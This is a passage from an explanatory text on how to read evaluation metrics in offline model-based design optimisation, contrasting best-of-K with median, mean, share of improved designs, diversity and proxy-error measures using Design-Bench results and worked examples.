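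The change of meaning seems to have begun with Kumar and Levine. They report the 50th percentile of the true scores to make their results comparable with those of Brookes and colleagues, who had taken percentiles of the predictions. In the same table, they give a maximum of 3.42 for their own method and 3.36 for Brookes and colleagues' method, and state that the results for earlier methods come from Brookes and colleagues' paper. If the 3.36 is the average true score of the designs the proxy scored highest, and the 3.42 is the highest of 100 true scores, the new method's lead could come entirely from the change of definition.

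An evaluator who follows Design-Bench can report both numbers without any extra measurements, because the oracle has already scored every design in the batch. The optimiser only has to mark its first choice. Some recent work judges a single choice, as Ma and Zhao do with their measure of regret.

### Ranking a larger pool first

Beckham and colleagues add a selection step between generating the designs and scoring them. Their optimiser is a diffusion model, which produces designs by gradually removing noise from random numbers, and it can produce as many as the evaluator wants. They proceed as follows:

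1. Generate a pool of designs much larger than K.
2. Predict the score of every design in the pool with a separate "validation" model.
3. Keep the K = 128 designs with the highest predictions.
4. Score those 128 with the ground-truth oracle and average the results.

Write $S$ for the pool, $\hat f_{\text{val}}$ for the validation model, and $s_1, \dots, s_K$ for the K designs in $S$ that this model ranks highest. The reported score is then

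$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} f(s_i)$$

For comparison with Design-Bench, they also report the maximum and the median of the same 128 true scores.

The sentence that introduces this equation in their paper says the ground-truth oracle ranks the designs, but the equation and the pseudocode both use the validation model, and they are the better guide. To rank the designs, the oracle would have to score the whole pool. With a pool of 10,000, that would take 10,000 measurements instead of 128, and the reported maximum would be the highest true score among all 10,000 designs. The average would also be at least as high as under the equation, because the oracle would select the 128 designs with the highest true scores.

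Beckham and colleagues train the validation model on the optimiser's dataset plus higher-scoring designs that Design-Bench withholds from optimisers. In the Ant task, they train the diffusion model on 10,004 robot bodies and the validation model on those plus the 15,005 better ones. For superconductors, they add a random half of the withheld materials to the validation model's training data. Someone with a real offline problem would have no such designs to train on, except any good ones they had held back from the dataset.

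On superconductors, two versions of the diffusion model had normalised best-of-128 scores of 0.645 and 0.664, against 0.518 for the best method in Design-Bench. Beckham and colleagues warn that their use of held-out data to choose between models makes a direct comparison difficult. Part of the lead may also come from the ranking step, which uses a better-informed model to pick the batch.

Filtering a pool is reasonable, since a practitioner would do it too, and a filter trained only on the optimiser's dataset is part of the optimiser. But the score then describes the generator and the filter together. An accurate filter can make a mediocre generator look good by finding its few successes in a large pool. If the filter is poor, it can make a good generator look bad, because a larger pool gives it more chances to pick designs that it overrates. A reader needs to know the size of the pool and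 the filter's training data to tell how much of the score to credit to the generator.

### Getting 128 designs out of every optimiser

An optimiser with a generative model can draw a batch of 128 samples from it, but some optimisers do not naturally produce a batch. Fu and Levine's own method has no generative model, so they optimised 128 separate designs at once. In Design-Bench, the designs in a gradient ascent batch differ mainly because they start from 128 different points.

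For gradient ascent, changing K changes the search as well as the number of measurements. With K = 10, it would start only from the ten best recorded designs, and with K = 1,000 it would also start from many weaker ones. Good starting points also protect the score if the search fails. If the search did not move at all, the batch would be the 128 best recorded designs, and its best-of-128 would equal the dataset best under any oracle that reproduces the recorded scores.

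In the NAS task, where the designs are settings for an image classifier, gradient ascent may never have left its starting points. All three versions scored 0.433, with no variation over eight runs, and the best design in the dataset scores 0.436. A search that stayed where it started could produce these results, but the published scores cannot confirm it.

Brookes and colleagues scored only the final protein from their gradient-based methods, rather than a batch, because these methods yield one protein at a time and converge quickly. To keep the comparison fair, they gave every method the same budget of 10,000 samples or gradient steps. If a gradient method converged early, they restarted it from a new random point until it had used up its budget. Kumar and Levine report about 3.25 for both the maximum and the 50th percentile of one of these methods, as one would expect from a single design.

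A later method called BDI also optimises one design at a time, and its result is fixed once the starting design is chosen. Its published scores on the Ant task are 0.962 for the 100th percentile and 0.569 for the 50th. These would be equal if the batch contained one design, or 128 copies of it, so the batch must contain different designs, presumably from separate runs with different starting points. A user who runs such a method once should not expect the best-of-128 score.

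### Why the number of designs matters

A large enough batch can beat the dataset best without any optimisation. Suppose that the $n$ recorded designs and K new ones all come from the same distribution, and that no two scores are equal. The best of all $n + K$ designs is equally likely to be any of them, so

$$P(\text{a new design beats the dataset best}) = \frac{K}{n + K}$$

With $n$ = 17,015, the probability is one half for an equally large batch and about 0.75% for K = 128. Fannjiang and Listgarten ran almost exactly this test as a baseline. They drew 17,015 new materials from the distribution that had produced the training data, and 0.0059% of them, or about one material, beat the best training label, as expected by chance.

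The number of designs scored also affects the result when the optimiser does find better designs. In the same experiment, the method of Brookes and colleagues beat the best training label with 0.11% of the selected materials, or about four in 3,400. A random 128 of those materials would include at least one of the four only about 13% of the time. Using the proxy to pick the 128 would probably not have helped much, because its ranking of the selected materials was close to random. The same search would therefore usually count as a success if the oracle scored all 3,400 designs, and as a failure if it scored 128.

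## Reading the maximum

Best-of-K is the highest true score in a batch of K proposals, or the quality someone would get by building all K designs and keeping the best one. It is still the main metric in recent work such as Sun, Chen and colleagues' *Training Diffusion Language Models for Black-Box Optimization* (2026), which compares 16 optimisers. A high value may mean that an optimiser usually produces good designs, but it may also come from one good design in a poor batch.

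### How the maximum depends on K and on spread

Suppose the true scores of an optimiser's designs are independent draws from one distribution, and let $F(t)$ be the share of its designs that score $t$ or less. The best of K designs scores $t$ or less only if all K of them do, so

$$P(\text{best-of-}K \le t) = F(t)^K$$

Setting this probability to one half gives the score that a batch has an even chance of beating. For K = 10, that requires $F(t) = 0.933$, so the best of ten is typically in the top 6.7% of what the optimiser produces. For K = 128, it is typically in the top 0.54%. The best score therefore tends to rise with batch size, by an amount that depends on how far the upper tail extends.

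If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected maximum is

$$E[\text{best-of-}K] = \mu + c_K\,\sigma$$

where $c_K$ is the expected maximum of K draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Statisticians call a quantity of this kind, the value at a given rank in a sorted sample, an order statistic. There is no simple exact formula for $c_K$, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* provides a numerical table, in which $c_{10}$ is 1.54 and $c_{128}$ is 2.59. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give the approximation $(0.2069 \ln \ln K + 0.942)^4$, which also comes to 2.59 at K = 128. The growth is slow: doubling a batch from 64 to 128 designs adds only a quarter of a standard deviation.

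Two imaginary optimisers, A and B, show the effect of spread. A's designs have a mean score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and B's have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Designs scored | Expected maximum for A | Expected maximum for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 128 | 1.02 | 0.93 |

B scores higher than A with ten designs but lower with 128, although neither optimiser has changed. Their scores are equal when $0.5 + 0.2c_K = 0.8 + 0.05c_K$, which gives $c_K = 2$. In the table of normal maxima, $c_K$ is 1.998 for 27 designs and 2.014 for 28, so A leads from K = 28 onwards. A laboratory that can test only ten designs would therefore choose the wrong optimiser if it relied on a benchmark with K = 128.

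Sun and colleagues saw a similar effect when they ran gradient ascent on a Gaussian process and changed only its prior assumptions about how quickly scores vary. On the DNA task TF Bind 8, the change raised the best-of-128 score from 0.666 to 0.843 but lowered the median from 0.623 to 0.441. If the scores in both batches were normally distributed, the new version would have the higher expected best score only when a user could test about seven designs or more.

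The formula's assumptions often fail in practice. The highest possible score on a lookup task such as TF Bind 8 is 1, so A could not reach 1.02 on it. Near-copies of one design count as little more than one draw, however many the batch contains. Sun and colleagues discard duplicates and keep generating until their optimiser has 128 different valid designs, which prevents exact copies but not near-copies.

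K should also include every design the oracle scores to find the maximum. *ROMO* (2023), which covers designs that are only partly adjustable, includes a protocol in which the oracle scores all the solutions from the last Q steps of the search and the evaluator reports the best. This takes the maximum over more designs than the search ends with, and it also removes the need to choose when to stop. Comparing the result with another optimiser's best-of-128 would be fair only if the oracle scored 128 designs for each.

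### How one good design hides a bad batch

Suppose an optimiser exploits its proxy so badly that only 2% of its proposals are any good. The probability that a batch of 128 contains at least one good design is still

$$1 - 0.98^{128} \approx 0.92$$

Suppose 2% of an optimiser's designs are good, with a true score of 0.9, and the rest score 0.1, while the proxy predicts 0.9 for all of them. The best true score in a batch of 128 will be 0.9 in about 92% of batches and 0.1 in the others, averaging 0.84. An optimiser whose every design scored 0.84 would get the same result. However, someone who built one randomly chosen proposal from the first optimiser would have a 2% chance of getting a good design, or an 18% chance if they built ten.

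Trabucco and colleagues tested CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that repeatedly samples new designs around the best ones it has found, as judged by a learned proxy. On Ant Morphology, its best-of-128 score averaged 1.214, higher than the score of any of the 25,009 recorded bodies, but its median score was −0.045, below that of the worst recorded body. The maximum also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.732, as expected when the score depends on a few rare successes.

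Averages over the best few designs show how much a score depends on a single success. Sun and colleagues report these averages for DiBO, a language model they trained to propose better designs. On TF Bind 8, its best design scored 0.946, its top five averaged 0.879 and its top twenty averaged 0.766. The best design in the dataset scored 0.439, so many of DiBO's designs were real improvements and the result did not depend on one lucky sequence, which the maximum alone could not have shown.

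### How noise inflates the maximum

So far the oracle has returned each design's true score. If it instead returns the true score plus random noise, the design with the highest reading tends to have both a high true score and noise that raised its reading. If 128 designs all have a true score of 0.80 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected maximum reading is $0.80 + 2.59 \times 0.05 = 0.93$. This is the same as B's best-of-128, although no design in the batch is better than 0.80.

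When the designs really do differ, the inflation is smaller. Let the true scores have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the noise standard deviation $s$, both normal. The readings then have standard deviation $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}$, and on average a fraction $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + s^2)$ of a design's lead over the mean is real. The expected inflation of the winning score is therefore

$$c_K\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}}$$

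For B, with noise as large as its true spread of 0.05, the highest reading would average 0.98 and the winner's true score 0.89.

The remedy is to score the winning design again and average only the new readings. The noise in these readings is as likely to be negative as positive, so their average is an unbiased estimate of that design's true score. It doesn't recover the true best-of-K, because the original noisy readings often pick a design other than the best one. B's best design would have a true score of about 0.93, but rescoring the winner gives 0.89. The lower figure is more useful to a user, who would have to choose from the same noisy readings.

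Researchers in a neighbouring field, quality-diversity optimisation, have dealt with this problem for longer. Their algorithms build a collection of good solutions that differ from one another. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) explains that an algorithm that scores each solution only once tends to keep solutions with lucky scores, until these make up most of the collection. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) measures this effect by scoring every kept solution N more times, averaging each solution's new scores and taking the highest average. The paper defines the "loss" as the drop from the original maximum to this corrected one, divided by the original. The algorithms never receive the extra scores.

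A little inflation remains after this correction, because the evaluator again picks the highest of many noisy numbers. With the 128 identical designs above and 25 new readings of each, the noise in each average would have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the corrected maximum would be about 0.83 rather than 0.80. The evaluator can avoid this by taking one more set of readings of the final winner.

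Re-scoring can change which method wins. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compares reward functions found by CMA-ES and by random search. During the search, each candidate's score came from three random seeds per training task, and the best CMA-ES candidate led the best random one, 0.707 to 0.610. The researchers then re-scored three finalists from each method on ten fresh seeds per task. All three CMA-ES finalists fell, by 0.096 to 0.179, and the random-search winner came out ahead, 0.632 to 0.596. Selection on noisy scores would explain the falls, but not why all three random-search finalists rose. The paper names the different sets of seeds as another possible cause.

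*The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reports a larger correction in a study of methods that improve an AI agent through repeated revision. During the revisions, the agents' scores on validation tasks appeared to rise by 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points. When the researchers ran each task eight times instead of once, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.4. These methods compared noisy scores in every round, so they had many more chances to keep a lucky version than an evaluator scoring one batch. The study is evidence that noise can account for an entire reported gain, but not that it usually does in design benchmarks.

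The Design-Bench oracles differ in how much of this noise they produce. For the two robot-body tasks, Trabucco and colleagues average 16 independent simulations, which cuts the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter. For Hopper, they run only one, so the top design is more likely to have won by luck. A lookup table or a random forest returns the same score every time, so re-scoring changes nothing. Its errors still inflate the maximum because the evaluator picks the highest-scoring design, but only a different oracle or a new measurement could correct them.

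### When the maximum exposes a failure

An optimiser can match the dataset best without finding a new design. Fu and Levine mention the trivial algorithm that returns the best recorded design, and gradient ascent, which starts from the 128 best recorded designs, would get the same score if it never moved. Doing nothing thus scores 0.565 on Ant and 0.884 on D'Kitty, the other robot-body task. In *Diversity By Design*, Yao, Gee and Bastani (2025) therefore report the difference between an optimiser's score and that of its dataset, which they call the "optimality gap".

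On Ant, gradient ascent's best-of-128 score averaged 0.293 over eight runs. The climb from the best recorded body therefore lost at least 0.27 on average, and none of the other 127 climbs ended high enough to make up the loss. In the simulator's own units, the best recorded body scores about 165, while the best of the 128 end points averaged −100. A single unlucky run cannot explain this, since the standard deviation over the eight runs was only 0.023. No percentile of a batch can be higher than its maximum, so every other percentile of the true scores must be at least as bad.

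The score alone shows that the search made the designs worse, but not that errors in the proxy were the cause. A step size that was much too large could also have moved the designs away from good starting points. Results with other proxies make proxy error the more likely explanation. Trabucco and colleagues also trained five proxies and climbed either their average prediction, which gave 0.445, or the lowest of the five predictions, which gave 0.479. Conservative objective models, which climb a proxy in much the same way but train it to avoid overestimating designs unlike the data, scored 0.944.

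The task is not too hard for gradient ascent either. Sun and colleagues reached 0.709 by gradient ascent on a Gaussian process, in experiments with only 500 recorded designs. On an earlier version of Ant, Fu and Levine used a single neural-network proxy, and the best of 128 proposals scored about 400 in the simulator's units, compared with 108.5 for the best design in the dataset. The failure is therefore specific to one combination of proxy and search settings.

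Scores below the dataset best are still common enough to be worth looking for. In Sun and colleagues' main comparison, 9 of the 64 best-of-128 scores are below it, including four on Ant. Some of these optimisers generate new designs instead of modifying recorded ones, so their batches may never have included the best recorded design. Even so, all 128 designs they gave the user to test were worse than one already in the dataset.

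An optimiser could easily hide such a failure by filling 127 places with its own proposals and the last with the best recorded design. If the oracle reproduces the recorded scores, the best-of-128 score could then never fall below the dataset best, and the 0.293 on Ant would have become 0.565. This is a sensible precaution for a real user, but in an evaluation it hides the one kind of failure that the maximum can expose. The evaluator should therefore leave recorded designs out of the batch or report the new ones separately.

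The comparison is unfair when the recorded scores are noisy, because the dataset best is then also the maximum of many noisy readings. If the oracle scored that design again, the result would probably be lower, and an optimiser that returned it unchanged would appear to have made it worse. Re-scoring the best recorded design with the same oracle makes the comparison fair. *Diffusion Models for Black-Box Optimization* (2023) reports a check of this kind for Hopper, running the oracle 20 times on each of the ten best recorded controllers. It attributes the mismatch with the recorded scores to what seems to be a known bug in Design-Bench, so noise is not the only problem on that task.

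### The case for the maximum

Yao and colleagues defend best-of-128 most directly. They argue that the main purpose of offline optimisation is to find a design with the highest possible true score, so a good maximum matters more than a good median. They have a stake in this argument, since their own method is not competitive on the median. It aims to produce at least some near-optimal designs in each batch by adding a reward for variety to the optimiser's objective. They also found that no method led on both measures, so an evaluator who wants a single winner has to decide which measure matters more.

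Their argument is sound for a laboratory that tests the whole batch. It can discard the failures, so 127 poor designs do no harm beyond using up measurements. Variety helps because the laboratory can't know in advance where the proxy is wrong. If all 128 designs come from one region and the proxy is wrong about that region, they all fail. A batch spread over several regions may have a lower average, but it is more likely to include one where the proxy is right. A's wide spread can therefore be an advantage over B.

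The advantage disappears if the user cannot test all K designs, or cannot tell from the tests which one is best. If a team can build only one or two robots, the best-of-128 score describes a design the team would probably never build.

An evaluator who has already scored 128 designs can estimate the result for a smaller budget without any new measurements. Sort the true scores so that $y_{(1)} \le \dots \le y_{(K)}$. If a user tests $k$ of the K designs, chosen at random, the expected score of the best one is

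$$\sum_{i=k}^{K} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{K}{k}}\; y_{(i)}$$

Each weight is the probability that the design at rank $i$ is the best of the $k$ tested. With $k = 128$ the formula gives best-of-128, and with $k = 1$ it gives the mean of the batch. With $k = 10$, the top design has a weight of only 7.8%, so a single lucky success cannot determine the score. A user with ten tests would normally test the ten designs the proxy ranks highest, and the evaluator can simulate this by taking the highest true score among those ten. If that score is lower than the random-choice estimate, the proxy's ranking did worse on that batch than random choice would on average.

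## Reading the median, the mean and the share of improved designs

A user who builds only a few of the K designs, or must use whatever gets built, depends on more than the best one. The median, the mean and the share of improved designs each measure a different part of this user's risk, and they often rank optimisers differently.

### What each statistic tells a user

For a batch of 128 designs, median-of-K is the average of the 64th and 65th scores in order. A user who builds one design chosen at random from the batch has about an even chance of getting at least this score. The chance is about one in four for the 75th percentile, which Dao and colleagues also calculate, and about 19 in 20 for the 5th.

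*Mean-of-K* is the average true score, which is also the expected score of one design picked at random. It matters most to someone who has to use the whole batch, including the failures. For example, a grower who plants equal plots of 128 new crop varieties gets a total harvest of 128 times the mean.

The *share improved* is the fraction of proposals that beat the dataset best, $y_{\text{best}}$:

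$$\text{share improved} = \frac{\big|\{\,i : f(x_i) > y_{\text{best}}\,\}\big|}{K}$$

Fannjiang and Listgarten call the share of improved designs the "percent chance of improvement". It helps a user decide how many tests to pay for. If $m$ of the $K$ designs are improvements and the user tests them in random order, the user finds the first improvement at test number $(K+1)/(m+1)$ on average. With eight improvements among 128 designs, that is about the 14th test.

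The inequality has to be strict, or a copy of the best recorded design would count as an improvement. Noise can cause the same mistake, because if the oracle adds symmetric noise to each score, about half of all exact copies will score higher than the original's true score. An evaluator with a noisy oracle should therefore re-score the apparent improvements, or require them to beat the dataset best by more than the noise.

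If the median is above the dataset best, at least half of the batch improves on it. If the median is below the dataset best, the share of improved designs can be anywhere from zero to one half.

### Four batches, four rankings

The table shows four imaginary batches of 128 designs from optimisers whose dataset best is 0.60.

| Batch | True scores | Maximum | Median | Mean | Share improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
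| Copies | All at 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Long shots | 120 at 0.05, 8 at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.106 | 6.25% |
| Steady gains | Evenly spread from 0.61 to 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Gains with crashes | 118 at 0.75, 10 at −5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 92% |

The batches rank differently on each statistic. The long shots have the highest maximum but the lowest median, and the batch with crashes has the highest median but the third-highest mean.

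The median is unaffected by the crashes. It would still be 0.75 if all 128 designs scored 0.75, and up to 63 of them could be arbitrarily bad without changing it. This is a serious problem if a failed design can wreck a test rig or poison a patient. The 5th percentile of this batch is −5, which reflects the failures, but the 10th percentile is 0.75 because the ten failures make up less than 8% of the batch. The median is also unaffected by rare successes. For the long shots, it would be 0.05 even if the eight good designs scored ten times higher.

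The mean has the opposite weakness. In the batch with crashes, 92% of the designs are better than any in the dataset, but the other 8% pull the mean down to half the value of the dataset's best design. Ten failures at −1.2 would have been enough to bring the mean below 0.60. If the only harm from a failure is a wasted test, the mean makes this batch look much worse than it is.

A normalised score of −5 can arise when the reference dataset covers a narrow range. In the NAS task, where each design is an image classifier, the raw and normalised scores that Trabucco and colleagues publish imply that the recorded classifiers range in accuracy only from 59.3% to about 70%. One optimiser proposed classifiers with an accuracy of 39.7%, which gives a normalised score of −1.895. A classifier that guessed at random among the ten types of image would score about −4.8. On a task scored by a lookup table,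 with the table's minimum set to 0, no design can score below 0, so ten complete failures would lower the mean of the fourth batch only to 0.69. How much a failure affects the mean therefore depends on the normalisation as well as on how bad the design is.

The median and the mean both reward an optimiser for repeating known designs. The batch of copies scores higher than the long shots on both measures, and higher than the batch with crashes on the mean, although no one needs an optimiser to produce copies. Only the share of improved designs gives the copies the lowest possible score, 0%. However, the share ignores the size of the gain. A batch of 128 designs at 0.601 would score 100%, the same as the steady gains, while the long shots score 6.25%, even though their eight improved designs are far better than anything in the other batches.

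### How often the typical proposal is an improvement

Papers that report Design-Bench results usually lead with the maximum. Trabucco and colleagues give best-of-128 scores in their main text and medians in an appendix. Their results cover six tasks and ten optimisers once ChEMBL and Hopper, whose published scores have known faults, are left out. The average best-of-128 score beats the best design in the dataset in 49 of the 60 combinations, but the average median beats it in only 22. In most cases, then, a user who built one proposal at random would probably have done better to build the best design in the dataset.

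The count of 49 includes one correction. A median can never be higher than the maximum of the same batch, so readers can compare the two to check published tables for errors. For the model inversion networks optimiser on Ant, the robot-body task, the published table lists a maximum of 0.445 and a median of 0.618. The optimiser's listed maximums on Ant, D'Kitty and Superconductor also match those of a gradient-ascent variant, down to the standard deviation, so someone probably copied the wrong values. Its raw score on Ant corresponds to a normalised maximum of about 0.91.

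The table below shows some of the largest changes in rank among the ten optimisers. CbAS, the method of Brookes and colleagues, favours designs that resemble the data. Bayesian optimisation here fits a Gaussian process to the proxy's predictions and selects the designs with the highest expected improvement.

| Task | Optimiser | Dataset best | Best-of-128 | Rank | Median-of-128 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
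| Ant | CMA-ES | 0.565 | 1.214 | 1 | −0.045 | 10 |
| Superconductor | CbAS | 0.400 | 0.503 | 3 | 0.111 | 10 |
| NAS | Gradient ascent | 0.436 | 0.433 | 7 (tied) | 0.433 | 3 (tied) |
| TF Bind 8 | Bayesian optimisation | 0.439 | 0.798 | 10 | 0.439 | 7 |

On superconductors, CbAS and gradient ascent have similar maximum scores, 93 and 96 kelvin, but their medians are about 21 and 88 kelvin. If the scores in a CbAS batch were roughly normal, the best of 128 would be 2.59 standard deviations above the median, so the standard deviation would be about 28 kelvin. Only about 3% of the CbAS materials, or four in 128, would then beat the dataset best of 74 kelvin, and the best of ten random picks would average about 64 kelvin. In a typical gradient-ascent batch, more than half of the materials beat 74 kelvin. A laboratory that could synthesise all 128 materials would have little reason to prefer either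 method, but one that could test only ten would do clearly better with gradient ascent, provided the random forest that scored the materials is accurate for them.

The last two rows look like real cases of the copying problem. Gradient ascent on NAS may never have moved from its starting points, yet it ties for third place on the median because most of the other optimisers made their typical design worse. For Bayesian optimisation on TF Bind 8, the median was 0.439, equal to the best score in the dataset, with no variation to three decimal places over eight runs. The same thing happened on TF Bind 10, where both figures are 0.467. The maximum varied between runs on both tasks, so the runs were not identical. Much of each batch probably consisted of the best recorded sequence or others with the same score. On TF Bind 8, this put Bayesian optimisation ahead of three methods on the median, including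 CbAS, even though the best designs from all three were considerably better than its own.

### Reversals reported with new methods

Fu and Levine report both statistics for NEMO, their method of making a proxy's predictions more cautious for designs unlike the data. On an early version of D'Kitty, the other robot-body task, the best design in the dataset scores 215.9 in the simulator's units. NEMO's best-of-128 score averaged 431.6, the highest of five methods, but its median was 180.8, the lowest. Gradient ascent on a single ordinary proxy had a maximum of 390.7 and a median of 255.3, and it was the only method whose median beat the best design in the dataset. NEMO's lead of 41 points on the maximum is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which is about 48. Its deficit of 75 points on the median is about twice the standard deviation of NEMO's median, so the lead is less certain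 than the deficit.

On Hopper, where the designs are robot controllers, NEMO's maximum score was 2,130, compared with 746 for model inversion networks. Its median was lower, at 390 compared with 520. The best recorded controller scores 1,362, so NEMO found some controllers that were far better than it, although the typical controller in NEMO's batches was far worse.

Fu and Levine's superconductor result shows why a reader should check the median separately. They write that NEMO outperforms every other method by a very large margin on both the maximum and the median. NEMO does so on the maximum, with 127.0 against 89.7 for Bayesian optimisation, but in the paper's own table Bayesian optimisation has the higher median, 72.4 against 66.4. Both medians are below the dataset best of 73.9, so at most about half of either method's materials were improvements in a typical run. Fu and Levine also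 write that a "significant number" of NEMO's superconductors beat the dataset best. They could have reported the share instead, because the oracle had already scored every design.

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* compares ten methods on seven tasks, and its own method has the highest average score on both the maximum and the median. Its lead is much larger on the maximum, where it averages 0.985 and the runner-up, a gradient-ascent variant, averages 0.852. On the median, it averages 0.590 and the runner-up, model inversion networks, averages 0.574. Model inversion networks rise from fifth on the maximum to second on the median, and Bayesian optimisation rises from ninth to fifth.

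The paper describes conservative models as the only method to beat the best training design on every task. That is true of the maximum. The median falls short of the dataset best on at least three of the seven tasks: 0.386 against 0.399 on Superconductor, 0.519 against 0.565 on Ant, and 0.375 against 1.0 on Hopper. (Hopper's faulty oracle makes the last comparison unfair, but the other two do not depend on it.)

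The weak median of DynAMO, the method of Yao and colleagues, is partly a result of how the method works. DynAMO penalises a batch whose distribution differs from a reference built from the recorded designs, in which a design with score $y$ has weight proportional to $e^{\tau y}$. A large $\tau$ concentrates the reference on the best recorded designs, while $\tau = 0$ weights all of them equally. Yao and colleagues used $\tau = 1$ throughout, to avoid tuning the method to particular tasks. The penalty therefore pushes some of the batch to resemble recorded designs that are merely decent, which lowers the median but leaves room for a few excellent designs. Yao and colleagues suggest that tuning $\tau$ and the strength of the penalty might improve the median.

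### Diversity and novelty

The maximum, median, mean and share improved don't measure how varied a batch is. They are the same for 128 identical designs at 0.90 as for 128 different designs at 0.90, though the varied batch is less exposed to a single error in the proxy. Yao and colleagues add that users often have requirements the score leaves out, such as a drug's toxicity or a part's manufacturing cost. A varied batch gives users more chances to find a design that also meets those requirements.

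An optimiser is not rewarded for this variety unless its objective includes it. Yao and colleagues prove that a generator that maximises the expected score puts all of its probability on the designs with the highest possible score. If there is only one such design, the ideal batch under this objective is 128 copies of it. The same applies to ranking optimisers by mean-of-K, because no batch can have a higher mean than one that repeats the best possible design.

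The most common measure of variety is *pairwise diversity*, the average distance between two different members of the batch:

$$\text{PD} = \frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j \ne i} d(x_i, x_j)$$

For designs made of numbers, Yao and colleagues use the straight-line distance as $d$. For sequences, they use the edit distance adjusted for length, where the edit distance is the number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other.

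Pairwise diversity can show that a best-of-128 score effectively describes a single design. Yao and colleagues ran gradient ascent from scattered starting points and submitted the 128 designs with the highest predictions from the whole search. On superconductors, the pairwise diversity of these batches was 0.0, compared with 66.0 for the dataset itself. The 128 designs were therefore practically identical, probably because they all came from the end of one climb, and 127 of them gave the optimiser no extra chance of a high score. The best true score averaged 36.0 on a scale of 0 to 100, below the dataset best of 40.0. Adding DynAMO to the same search raised both the diversity, to 129, and the best score, to 44.2.

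Pairwise diversity can also be misleading. Suppose designs lie on a line from 0 to 1. A batch with 64 copies of the design at 0 and 64 of the design at 1 has a pairwise diversity of 0.50. A batch of 128 designs spaced evenly along the line has a pairwise diversity of 0.34, although it contains 64 times as many distinct designs. An evaluator who reports pairwise diversity should therefore also report the number of distinct designs.

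Yao and colleagues give two further measures. *Minimum novelty* is the average distance from each proposal to the nearest design in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and *L1 coverage* is the range that the batch spans in each of the $n$ design variables, averaged over the variables:

$$\text{MN} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\min_{x \in \mathcal{D}} d(x_i, x), \qquad \text{L1C} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v=1}^{n}\max_{i \ne j}\,|x_{i,v} - x_{j,v}|$$

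Minimum novelty detects copying, since a batch of recorded designs scores 0. Measuring it would show whether the Bayesian optimisation batches on TF Bind 8 were copies, which their true scores can only suggest. Coverage is easier to inflate because it depends only on the extremes. In the example on the line, the batch that repeats two designs and the batch of 128 evenly spaced designs both have a coverage of 1.

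High values of these measures do not by themselves show that an optimiser is good, because a program that proposed random designs would score well on all three even though most of its designs would be useless. High novelty is also a warning sign, because a proxy is least reliable far from its training data. Diversity and novelty are useful for comparing batches with similar true scores, and for checking whether a good maximum came from many separate attempts or from one.

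### Several objectives

When designs have several scores, such as a drug's potency and its safety, a batch may have no single best member, so evaluators often report its *hypervolume*. They first choose a reference point, which is a poor score on each objective. Each design covers the box between the reference point and its own scores, and the hypervolume is the total volume that the boxes cover, counting overlaps once. For example, with two objectives and a reference point of (0, 0), a batch with scores (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8) has a hypervolume of 0.37, slightly more than the 0.36 of a single design at (0.6, 0.6). If the reference point moves to (0.2, 0.2), the batch's hypervolume falls to 0.09 and the single design's to 0.16, which reverses their ranking. Because the reference point can decide the ranking, evaluators should fix it before they see any results. Hypervolume also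 shares the main weakness of best-of-K, since adding 125 terrible designs to the batch of three would not lower it.

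## Comparing predicted and true scores for the same designs

True scores show whether a batch's designs are good, but an evaluator also needs the proxy's predictions for the same designs to tell whether the proxy's errors misled the search. On Ant, the robot-body task, gradient ascent started from bodies that scored up to 0.565, and the best of its 128 end points averaged 0.293. If the proxy predicted 1.2 for the end points, its errors led the search to bad designs. If it predicted 0.3, its predictions were accurate and the search failed for another reason, such as taking steps so large that they overshot.

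The predictions are easy to collect, but they have to come from the version of the proxy that chose the designs, because some optimisers retrain the proxy during the search. They also have to be in the same units as the true scores. Many proxies predict standardised scores, in which the dataset's mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. The evaluator can convert a standardised prediction $z$ back to the original units as $m + sz$, where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the dataset's original scores. If a proxy was trained only to rank designs, its predictions have no meaningful units, so the evaluator can compare only their order with that of the true scores.

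### Four measures

For the same five imaginary superconductors, A to E, the proxy predicts critical temperatures of 110, 100, 95, 90 and 85 kelvin, while the true temperatures are 40, 70, 96, 80 and 60 kelvin.

| Measure | Definition | Value for A to E |
|---|---|---|
| Mean proxy gap | Average of prediction minus true score | 26.8 kelvin |
| Root mean squared error | Square root of the average squared difference | 36.1 kelvin |
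| Rank correlation | Agreement between the two orderings, from −1 to 1 | −0.3 |
| Top-pick loss | Best-of-K minus top-pick score | 56 kelvin |

For K designs without ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between design $i$'s rank by prediction and its rank by true score. Superconductor A, which the proxy ranks first and the truth ranks last, contributes $4^2 = 16$ of the total of 26.

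The gap and the root mean squared error are linked by

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \text{gap}^2 + \text{variance of the errors}$$

In the example, the proxy's predictions for the batch are too high by 26.8 kelvin on average, and the errors have a standard deviation of 24.2 kelvin. The average error would disappoint a user but would not affect the choice of design, because it raises every prediction equally. The proxy ranks A ahead of C because its errors vary from design to design.

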